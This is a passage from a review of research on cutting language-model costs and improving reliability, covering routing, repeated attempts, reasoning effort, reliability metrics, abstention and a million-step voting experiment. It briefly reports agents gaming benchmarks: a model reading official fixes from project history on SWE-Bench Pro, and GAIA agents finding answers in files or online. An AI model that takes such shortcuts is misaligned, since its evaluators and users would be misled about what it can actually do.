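Most cascades call their models in a fixed order. *RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a router that can call any model first, read the answer, and then either stop or call another. It makes at most three calls per question. On the ten datasets from LLMRouterBench, one setting of the router scored 67.3 percent and cost $85.41, while GPT-5 scored 65.1 percent and cost $124.81, a saving of 31.6 percent for the router.

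Simpler routing already offered most of that saving, since Avengers-Pro had matched GPT-5 at 31.7 percent lower cost in the original benchmark. In the new tests, Avengers-Pro cost $107.88 to reach about the same accuracy as the $85.41 setting, so the new method itself saved about 21 percent. Its most accurate setting scored 68.8 percent but cost $180.22, 44 percent more than GPT-5. Based on the single-model scores that Huang and colleagues list, using the best model for each dataset would have given 69.1 percent.

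The test was also easier than real use because the router had trained on other questions from the same ten datasets and its input included a label for the dataset. When the researchers replaced the three models it used most with three it had not seen, without retraining the router, its average on nine datasets fell from 59.3 to 54.0 percent. After retraining, it averaged 60.6 percent with the new models. An operator who regularly changes models would have to retrain the router to keep most of the benefit.

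### Predicting failure before the answer

A router usually judges a request from its text. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, looked inside the model instead. After the model had read a question and before it wrote anything, they recorded its activations and used a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict whether it would answer correctly. Their router picked the model with the highest value of

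predicted chance of success − weight × cost

where the weight sets how much accuracy the operator will give up to save money.

The router chose among two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model run at three levels of reasoning effort. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it matched the 92 percent accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70 percent less money. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it matched the strongest option's 93.3 percent for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On the easier GSM8K problems, it chose a small mathematics model that scored 94.5 percent for $0.34, compared with 94.4 percent for about $2.40 with high-effort reasoning.

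The probes became less accurate as the model reasoned longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the chance that a probe ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong fell from 78 percent at low reasoning effort to 64 percent at high effort. A more complex probe recovered most of the loss. The drop may be partly because long reasoning can change the outcome after the probe has made its prediction.

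Every model also needs its own probe, and each one has to process the prompt before the router can compare the predictions. The main cost figures are based on the models' output, so they would understate the cost of routing long prompts. Operators can't use the method with models sold only through an interface that hides the activations. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming.

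### Why published savings disagree

A router can appear to save money just because it is compared with an expensive model. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $229.89 and scored 60.8 percent. A company that used Gemini as its baseline could send every request to GPT-5 and report a 45 percent saving and higher accuracy. The fair comparison is with the best single model at the same budget, as in Bouchard's study.

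The same method can also give different results on the same benchmark. FrugalGPT scored 59.7 percent at $59.15 in tests by Li and colleagues, and 66.4 percent at $124.31 in tests by Huang and colleagues. The two teams split the questions differently and used different software to represent the text of the questions. It is also clear from the costs that they ran the cascade at very different settings. Huang and colleagues' version cost about as much as GPT-5 alone.

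Savings also depend on which models are available and how difficult the work is. In agent tests by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, a 30-billion-parameter model and a frontier model differed in accuracy by only 8 percentage points. LangChain notes that this left little room for routing to improve accuracy. On such work, an operator might do better to use the cheaper model for every request.

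Many published figures leave out the cost of judging answers. In the earlier $3.60 example, suppose that a mid-priced model judges each answer from the cheap model, reading 1,000 tokens at $2 per million and writing 50 at $12 per million. Judging would add $2.60 per thousand requests and reduce the saving from 76 to 59 percent. If the frontier model did the judging, at $5 and $30 per million, the saving would be only 33 percent.

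Changing models mid-conversation can also lose the benefit of the prompt cache, because one model can't normally use another's stored keys and values. With 40,000 tokens of history, rereading the text from Kimi K3's cache would cost 1.2 cents. Reading it for the first time with a model whose list price is $0.50 per million input tokens, a sixth of K3's, would cost 2 cents.

Some large savings come from several changes at once. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes an experiment published in December on a benchmark of banking tasks. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's typical failures and, in one of three budget settings, sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success rates on held-out tasks. Because the instructions also changed, the 93 percent saving can't be attributed to routing alone.

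The 7 percent figure excludes developers' time, and the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. If the frontier model cost $1 per task, the method would save 93 cents per task, and $10,000 of development work would pay for itself after about 10,800 tasks. A bank that handles thousands of these tasks a day would recover the money within days, but a small office might never recover it, especially if it had to rewrite the instructions for each new model.

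## Experiments on longer reasoning and repeated attempts

An operator can also keep the same model and use more computation for each request. The model can reason for longer, revise a draft, or make several independent attempts. If it makes several attempts, the system can take the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency, or choose one attempt using a selector, such as a set of program tests or a trained scoring model.

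Coverage is another name for pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right attempt, and no selector can do better than that.

### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far coverage can rise. Two Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets covering mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. On 128 competition mathematics problems, the smaller model's coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000.

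Selecting the right answer from the attempts hardly improved over the same range. The researchers tried majority voting, a trained scoring model, and a vote weighted by the model's scores, and the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. A right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts adds to coverage but is too rare to win a vote.

Program tests can find a rare correct solution among many failed attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. The 56 percent is coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, as judged by the benchmark's own tests. A developer fixing a new bug may have no such test to identify the correct attempt.

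### Matching the method to the difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked how best to use a fixed amount of computation. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics questions, sorted into five levels by how often the model answered them correctly.

In one experiment, a trained model scored each step of a language model's solutions. The system used the scores either to choose among complete attempts or to guide beam search, which drops low-scoring partial solutions and continues the others. Beam search did better on fairly hard questions. On easy ones, its accuracy fell as its compute budget grew, apparently because it found solutions that scored well but were wrong. No method made much progress on the hardest questions, which the language model rarely answered correctly.

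In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to revise wrong answers. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. The model also turned about 38 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the system had to choose among the drafts. Picking the best method for each level of difficulty could save up to three quarters of the computation, not counting the 2,048 attempts per question used to estimate difficulty.

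Snell and colleagues then compared this approach with a single answer from a model about 14 times as large. They counted the computation for training as well as use. If M is the ratio of the models' sizes and R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in training, then the smaller model can spend

M + 3 × (M − 1) ÷ R

times its usual computation on each answer. With M = 14, this is 258 times when R is 0.16 but only 16 times when R is 22. The smaller model generally did better on easy questions or with light use, and the larger one on hard questions or with heavy use. An operator choosing between two finished models saves nothing on training, so the budget is just 14 times.

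### Voting usually beats self-criticism

Snell and colleagues trained their model to revise, but many systems ask a model without this training to criticise its own work. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared self-criticism methods with majority voting at the same number of generated tokens. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method did reliably worse. On competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7 percent with three rounds of criticism and rewriting, and 73.0 percent with voting.

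Mirzaei also compared two ways of selecting an answer from the same eight attempts. On competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0 percent when it picked the best attempt itself and 69.3 percent when the most common answer was used. Coverage was identical, so the whole gap came from selection. For the largest model, the gap was one or two points and could have been due to chance. These are small models from before long reasoning became common, so the results may not hold for current frontier models.

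Voting isn't always the best choice. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no strategy was best in every case.

### Fewer bits and more tries

Repeated attempts are especially attractive on a personal computer, where memory limits the size of the model but arithmetic units are often idle. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) tested whether several attempts by a smaller or more compressed model could replace one attempt by a model that needs far more memory. They generated 50 programs per task on four programming benchmarks.

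The system ran each program on the tests available to it. Among the programs that passed, it chose the one whose tokens the model had assigned the highest average probability. If none passed, it chose from all the programs by the same rule. Separate tests then checked whether the chosen program was correct. The table compares two 16-bit Qwen2.5-Coder models on an Nvidia B200.

| Benchmark | 32B model, one try | 7B model, eight tries | Speed of 7B relative to 32B |
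|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.9% | 77.8% | 2.0× |
| HumanEval+ | 85.1% | 89.4% | 2.2× |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.1% | 27.5% | 5.9× |
| BigCodeBench | 56.6% | 62.7% | 1.3× |

The smaller model used less than a quarter as much memory as the larger one, counting parameters and cache. However, only the smaller model benefited from the tests. The larger one would also do better with several tries, if the operator had enough memory and time.

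In a second experiment, Galanti and colleagues changed only the precision of Qwen3.6-27B. They compared the 16-bit version, which takes up 54.7 gigabytes, with a one-bit version that takes up 3.8 gigabytes.

| Benchmark | One try, 16-bit | One try, 1-bit | Tries 1-bit needs to catch up | Coverage in 50 tries, 16-bit | Coverage in 50 tries, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3% | 85.5% | 2 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
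| MBPP+ | 77.2% | 68.9% | 4 | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8% | 14.6% | 2 | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 26.7% | 19.2% | 2 | 70.8% | 72.3% |

Compression made the model less reliable on each attempt but hardly reduced the range of tasks it could solve, so two to four attempts made up for the loss. The LiveCodeBench scores are low partly because only about a quarter of the answers had the required format.

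Giving the one-bit model enough tries to match the 16-bit model saved memory but did not always save time. On the B200, the one-bit model with that many tries was slower than the 16-bit model on three of the four benchmarks. With four tries, it was also slower than the 16-bit model on an Apple M3 Max, but about 1.6 times as fast on a newer M5 Pro.

Selecting a correct program was harder when the model had to write its own tests. With 50 tries, a 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.9 percent on BigCodeBench using the benchmark's tests and 53.5 percent using its own. The model's tests often gave the same results for right and wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, another problem was that 57 percent of tasks had no correct program to select even after 500 tries.

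### Choosing how long a model reasons

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different effort settings on mathematics, science questions and two agent benchmarks. Models often solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also cost more to run on tasks they could solve at every setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on these tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it made about twice as many model calls.

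Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

Some of the apparent benefit of higher reasoning effort came from the model finding published answers. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in the project's history on 16 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks at low effort and 75 percent at very high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at very high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent.

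Sun and colleagues also tested a cascade within one model, which answered first at its lowest effort and tried again at its highest only if an external check rejected the first answer. Compared with always using the highest effort, this saved a median of 25 percent on the mathematics problems, 42 percent on the science questions and 16 percent on the corrected software tasks. Success rates were at least as high, but a perfect check nearly guarantees that, because it keeps every correct first answer and retries every wrong one. An imperfect check would let some wrong first answers through.

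Weaker models may gain more from extra effort. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested how well models identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. It found that extra effort raised GPT-5 Nano's accuracy from 77.0 to 84.3 percent, but GPT-5.5's only from 95.0 to 95.6 percent.

### Making reasoning shorter

Cutting off reasoning at a fixed length can greatly reduce accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-4B on four reasoning benchmarks. Lowering the limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 reduced average accuracy from 62.4 to 31.9 percent, because 93 percent of the answers hit the limit before they were finished. Versions of the model trained to reason briefly used about 2,000 tokens and stayed within 1.4 points of the original accuracy.

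Training for brevity can also remove reasoning that the model needs. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a penalty for each token shortened a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems from 78 to 29 tokens, but accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. The original answers were already short, so they probably contained little unnecessary reasoning.

A single limit on reasoning length is hard to set for all problems. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports that correct answers took about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. In training, however, a single penalty for all problems worked better than separate limits for each. The single penalty shortened reasoning by only 5.9 percent, and accuracy fell from 81.3 to 80.3 percent.

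Larger savings may be possible. During the training described in *ExpThink* (2026), answers averaged about 6,300 tokens when the shortest correct answer recorded for each problem averaged about 1,000. This gap overstates the possible saving, because the shortest of many attempts may be partly due to luck, and the model can't predict which short attempt will be right.

A vote among five attempts can stop as soon as three answers match, because the remaining attempts cannot change the result. If each attempt is right 80 percent of the time and all wrong answers are the same, this takes 3.6 attempts on average, 27 percent fewer than five, but running them one after another takes longer than running them all at once. *DynScaling* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) instead divided a fixed number of attempts among many questions, giving more to those whose answers disagreed. It reports better results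 than ordinary voting, but the method also showed the model some of its earlier attempts, so the gain did not come from the division alone. The method would give few extra attempts to a question on which the model keeps making the same mistake.

### When a small model with more attempts costs less

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, September 2026) helps explain where extra attempts stop being worthwhile. The researchers tested five distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on adding numbers, checking brackets, finding an item in a list, and deciding whether a string had an even number of ones. They made the tasks harder by lengthening them.

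The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the sums got longer, but it fell more slowly for larger models. Doubling the number of parameters let a model typically handle sums about 1.6 times as long. Larger models cost more per token and their correct answers were not consistently shorter, so their advantage was that they succeeded more often.

For addition, the success rate is approximately exp(−n/s), where n is how many numbers are added and s is 26.4 for the smallest model and 363.5 for the largest. If computation per attempt is proportional to the number of parameters and retries stop once a perfect check confirms a correct answer, the average computation per success is as follows, in units of one attempt by a 1-billion-parameter model.

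| Numbers to add | 1.5B success rate | 1.5B cost | 70B success rate | 70B cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 10 | 87% | 80 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 66 | 76% | 92 |
| 200 | 0.05% | 2,900 | 58% | 121 |

The small model costs one-eighth as much as the larger one for 50 numbers, but 24 times as much for 200. The exact figures assume the simplified curve and independent attempts, and the study covered only one family of models. But if the success rate falls exponentially with length, retries will eventually cost more than using a larger model, even with perfect selection.

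Programming results also differ between easier and harder benchmarks. On a server with no idle capacity, four attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model take slightly less computation than one by a 32-billion-parameter model. In tests by Galanti and colleagues, the smaller model beat the larger one on HumanEval+ with only two attempts, scoring 85.7 percent to the larger model's 85.1. On the harder LiveCodeBench, it scored 24.2 percent with four attempts, below the larger model's 27.1.

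Brown and colleagues found that, for the same computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on mathematics and formal proofs. A proof checker can pick out the valid proofs from the attempts, but voting could not do the same for correct answers to ordinary mathematics problems. On competitive programming, the larger model was almost always the better use of computation.

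When answers can't be checked exactly, results differ widely. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026), voting over four answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama came within 4 points of GPT-4o-mini on school mathematics at 43 percent lower cost. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with a trained selector beat a 405-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. But in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), even the most heavily scaled 8-billion-parameter systems scored below a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model and used more computation.

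At equal cost, a small model with more attempts is therefore better for short programs with good tests, formal proofs that it can find, and questions that it usually answers correctly. A larger model is better for problems that the small one almost never solves, and for open-ended work where nobody can cheaply recognise the right attempt. Spare computing capacity is another reason to use the small model, but extra attempts don't help if it never produces a correct answer.

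## Measurements of reliability and experiments on reducing errors

An average success rate doesn't measure an agent's consistency, so researchers run the same tasks repeatedly and under varied conditions.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for AI agents, based on four dimensions that recur in how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability.

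| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take actions in the same order, and use similar time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats or tool interfaces change, and when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration (whether tasks with 80 percent confidence succeed 80 percent of the time), discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures), and the Brier score, which combines the two |
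| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how severe the violations are |

Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. An agent that completes a task on all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

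Each robustness metric is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. For predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task how confident it was in its result. The Brier score is

1 − average of (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that reports 90 percent confidence scores 0.99 if it succeeded and 0.19 if it failed.

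Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time.

### Accuracy rose more than reliability

The final version of the study covers 15 models: six from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5), four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash) and five from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.7). Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, lists the same 15, so neither has results for Claude Fable 5.2 or other models from late 2026.

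The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of the airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, because another team had found errors in the other 24. The agents attempted every task five times. Further tests reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail at random, and altered data formats.

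Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In the tracker's table, the least accurate agent has an accuracy of 16.7 percent and a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate has 80.0 percent and 0.85. These figures exaggerate how much more accuracy improved than reliability, because reliability had less room to rise. The gap to a perfect score shrank by about three quarters for accuracy and about half for reliability.

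Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Eight of the 15 agents lost no accuracy when tools failed at random, but agents lost between 4 and 24 percent of their accuracy when the request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

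### How far reliability restates accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because current agents are far from perfect and two equally accurate ones can fail in different ways. They accept that a perfect agent would not need this, since an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence.

The tracker's figures support both sides. Across the 15 agents, accuracy correlates at 0.92 with overall reliability and 0.93 with predictability, but only 0.54 with consistency and 0.31 with robustness. Some of the link with predictability comes from how predictability is calculated, since an agent that always claims full confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The overall score therefore adds little to accuracy for these agents, and the separate metrics are more useful. For example,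 two agents with accuracies of 50.3 and 52.8 percent scored 0.99 and 0.85 for robustness.

Consistency can also mislead when read without accuracy. The least accurate agent had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, because it failed so regularly.

### Are two benchmarks enough?

Results from two benchmarks show that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates, but they don't establish how fast reliability is improving in general. The trend already differs between the two. Each benchmark was run with only one harness, and with 26 tasks in τ-bench, a single task accounts for almost 4 percentage points. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 survey, warns that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

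Faults in the test set-up can also make agents look unreliable. The Princeton team found that in earlier GAIA runs, agents could read the answers in a file or look them up online, and that a missing software component made them fail every task with a spreadsheet. The original formula for outcome consistency also wrongly gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. The team has corrected all these faults.

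Neither benchmark was designed to show how reliability changes with task length. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Beyond pass@1* with 396 tasks and ten open models. They ran each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. The table shows averages for the simpler harness. Its last three columns give partial credit for unfinished work, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Time a person would need | Tasks completed | Software | Web research | Document processing |
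|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Scores halved on software tasks but barely changed on document processing. One reason is that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how much work an agent must do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

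Short tasks were a poor guide to performance on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air and MiniMax M2.5 did about equally well on the shortest tasks, completing 94.9 and 93.9 percent of them, but GLM-4.5 Air completed 66.7 percent of the longest tasks, compared with 82.8 percent for MiniMax M2.5.

As tasks got longer in Khanal and colleagues' data, success fell more slowly than a constant failure rate per minute would predict, though they argue that it fell faster. They treated tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours as about four times as long as those of up to 5 minutes, when the true ratio is at least six. At a constant rate, DeepSeek V3's success rate of 92.9 percent on the shortest tasks would fall to 64 percent or less on the longer ones, but it completed 84.8 percent of them. The other nine models also did better than predicted. The data therefore fit Ord's later finding, described earlier, that failures become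 less frequent as a task goes on.

The study also found that the strongest models' results varied about 2.5 times as much on longer tasks. This measure, too, partly reflects accuracy, because the variance of a success-or-failure result with success rate p is p(1 − p), which grows as p falls from near 100 percent towards 50. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9 percent on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83.2 percent on the two longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, compared with the measured 2.6.

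### Declining to answer

A model can make fewer errors by saying "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models often guess instead. Initial training teaches a model regular patterns, such as spelling, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a model produces false statements at least about twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after initial training.

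Later training could correct this, but most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

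p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

where p is the chance of being right. This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, while one with a 60 percent chance loses 0.6.

Figures in OpenAI's post about this research, *Why language models hallucinate*, show that accuracy scores can leave out a lot about a model's performance. Two models had about the same accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

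| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini's error rate was 49 percentage points lower than the other model's, while its rate of right answers was only 2 points lower. It still guessed too often for many purposes. If each error subtracted as much from the score as a right answer added, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of declining, because the models also differ in other ways.

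In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice, then judged whether their own two answers agreed. If they did, the system submitted the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer. Compared with answering once, this method reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

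The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. Models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, and the agreement check improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they were still answering questions they should have declined.

The agreement check takes three model calls instead of one, and it misses errors that the model repeats. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, which the check would catch. When they asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, so two wrong answers would often agree.

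Asking a model how confident it is would be cheaper, but this works only if the model reports lower confidence when it fails than when it succeeds. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 percent is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports can't be used to choose which tasks to decline. In the Princeton tracker, the chance that an agent reported higher confidence for a success than for a failure ranged from 54 percent, for the most accurate agent, to 75 percent. Random confidence would give 50 percent.

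### Retrieving sources

In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer from their text instead of from memory. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced false statements. But they warn that it doesn't prevent mistakes in calculation, and that a model trained under right-or-wrong grading may still guess when the search finds nothing useful.

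A model that declines to answer when its search fails can avoid many errors while losing few correct answers. Suppose that the search finds the right passage for 90 percent of questions, that the model reads the passage correctly 95 percent of the time, and that when the search fails, the model guesses with a 20 percent chance of being right. It would answer 87.5 percent of questions correctly and 12.5 percent wrongly. If it instead declined whenever the search failed, correct answers would fall by only 2 percentage points, to 85.5 percent, and wrong answers would fall to 4.5 percent.

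There is little evidence on how large the benefit is with current models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that the best models get about a third of facts wrong and that search tools help, but the article is a lightly edited AI summary of Google's paper.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes tests in which 3 to 20 percent of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. Checking the sources in the first reply is therefore especially worthwhile.

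Retrieval adds the cost of searching and of processing more text. At Kimi K3's list price, 10,000 tokens of retrieved documents would add 3 cents to a request. But a reader can then compare the answer with the source, which is often quicker than researching the question again.

### Forcing valid output formats

Software that uses a model's output often needs it in a fixed format, such as a list of named fields. Constrained decoding guarantees that format. At each step, the server sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and chooses from the rest. This takes little extra computation, but the content can still be wrong, such as the amount in a correctly formatted refund request.

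Bad formatting can also be a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model choose single moves in a puzzle and compared two ways of handling badly formatted answers. The program either repaired the format and kept the answer, or discarded the answer and asked again. The team counted the moves on which the first two accepted answers were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been at most one or two such moves. There were many more when the program repaired answers, and fewer when it discarded them.

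Errors were also more common in very long answers. The error rate was around one in a thousand for short answers, but about one in ten for those over roughly 700 tokens. The experiment didn't test constrained decoding, but forcing the model to follow the format could hide formatting mistakes that would otherwise signal a wrong answer. Where another attempt is cheap, an operator may do better to let the model break the format and then discard the result.

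### Tools and clearer instructions

A tool can replace an unreliable prediction with an exact calculation. For example, a one-line program counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly every time. But an extra tool also gives the agent more text to read and more decisions to make, and it doesn't always help.

In the second harness tested by Khanal and colleagues, agents could save notes that then appeared in the prompt at every later step. For each of the ten models, this lowered the partial-credit score or made no difference, although notes could be expected to help on long tasks, where an agent can lose track of earlier work. They suggest that taking and rereading notes used up steps the agent needed for the task. The result applies to one simple kind of memory, and other designs might do better.

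Clearer instructions can change a model's behaviour at almost no cost. In a 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, stating the penalty for errors was enough to make models decline to answer more often. But Rabanser and colleagues found in rewording tests that seemingly harmless changes in wording can also lower accuracy. Operators should therefore test new instructions on several phrasings of each request, since an improvement on one may not carry over to the others.

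### A million steps without an error

In the most ambitious of these experiments, Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at the technology company Cognizant, split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible steps and held a vote on each. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

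The new system called the model separately for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The prompts left out the rest of the history, so that text could not interfere with the model's answer.

For each move, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer wins with probability

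pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing the whole task without an error is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. With an accuracy of 99.9 percent per step and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so a million-step task has a 99.9 percent chance of success. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. The table shows the smallest lead that gives at least a 95 percent chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle.

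| Errors per answer | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 10.0 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a far longer task would need only a few more votes per step. The steps must be small, though, because at 99 percent accuracy per move, a single answer covering 1,000 moves would be entirely right only 0.004 percent of the time, and voting would almost never finish.

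The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning tokens, and required a lead of three votes to choose each move. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It needed more than three million calls, though the calls for each move could run in parallel. Most moves needed only the minimum number of votes, but one took 18 rounds.

Meyerson and colleagues estimated that, of the proprietary models they tested, GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest cost for the whole task, although GPT-4.1-nano was cheaper per token and o3-mini made fewer errors. In this case, splitting the task and voting replaced a larger model.

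The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers knew the steps in advance and put a correct strategy in every prompt. With that strategy, the model needs only the position of the disks and the previous move to choose the next one. Each move has one right answer, so a program can count matching votes. In most office work, however, someone has to decide what the steps are, and voting on each step can't correct a bad plan. Two good versions of a paragraph will also rarely match word for word, which makes votes harder to count.

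The steps were also about equally easy, but a single hard step can ruin the result. If the model chose the right move on one step only 40 percent of the time and otherwise always made the same mistake, requiring a three-vote lead would lower that step's success rate to 23 percent, and the whole task could succeed no more often than that. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make the model less likely to repeat a mistake. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, with models proposing the steps themselves.

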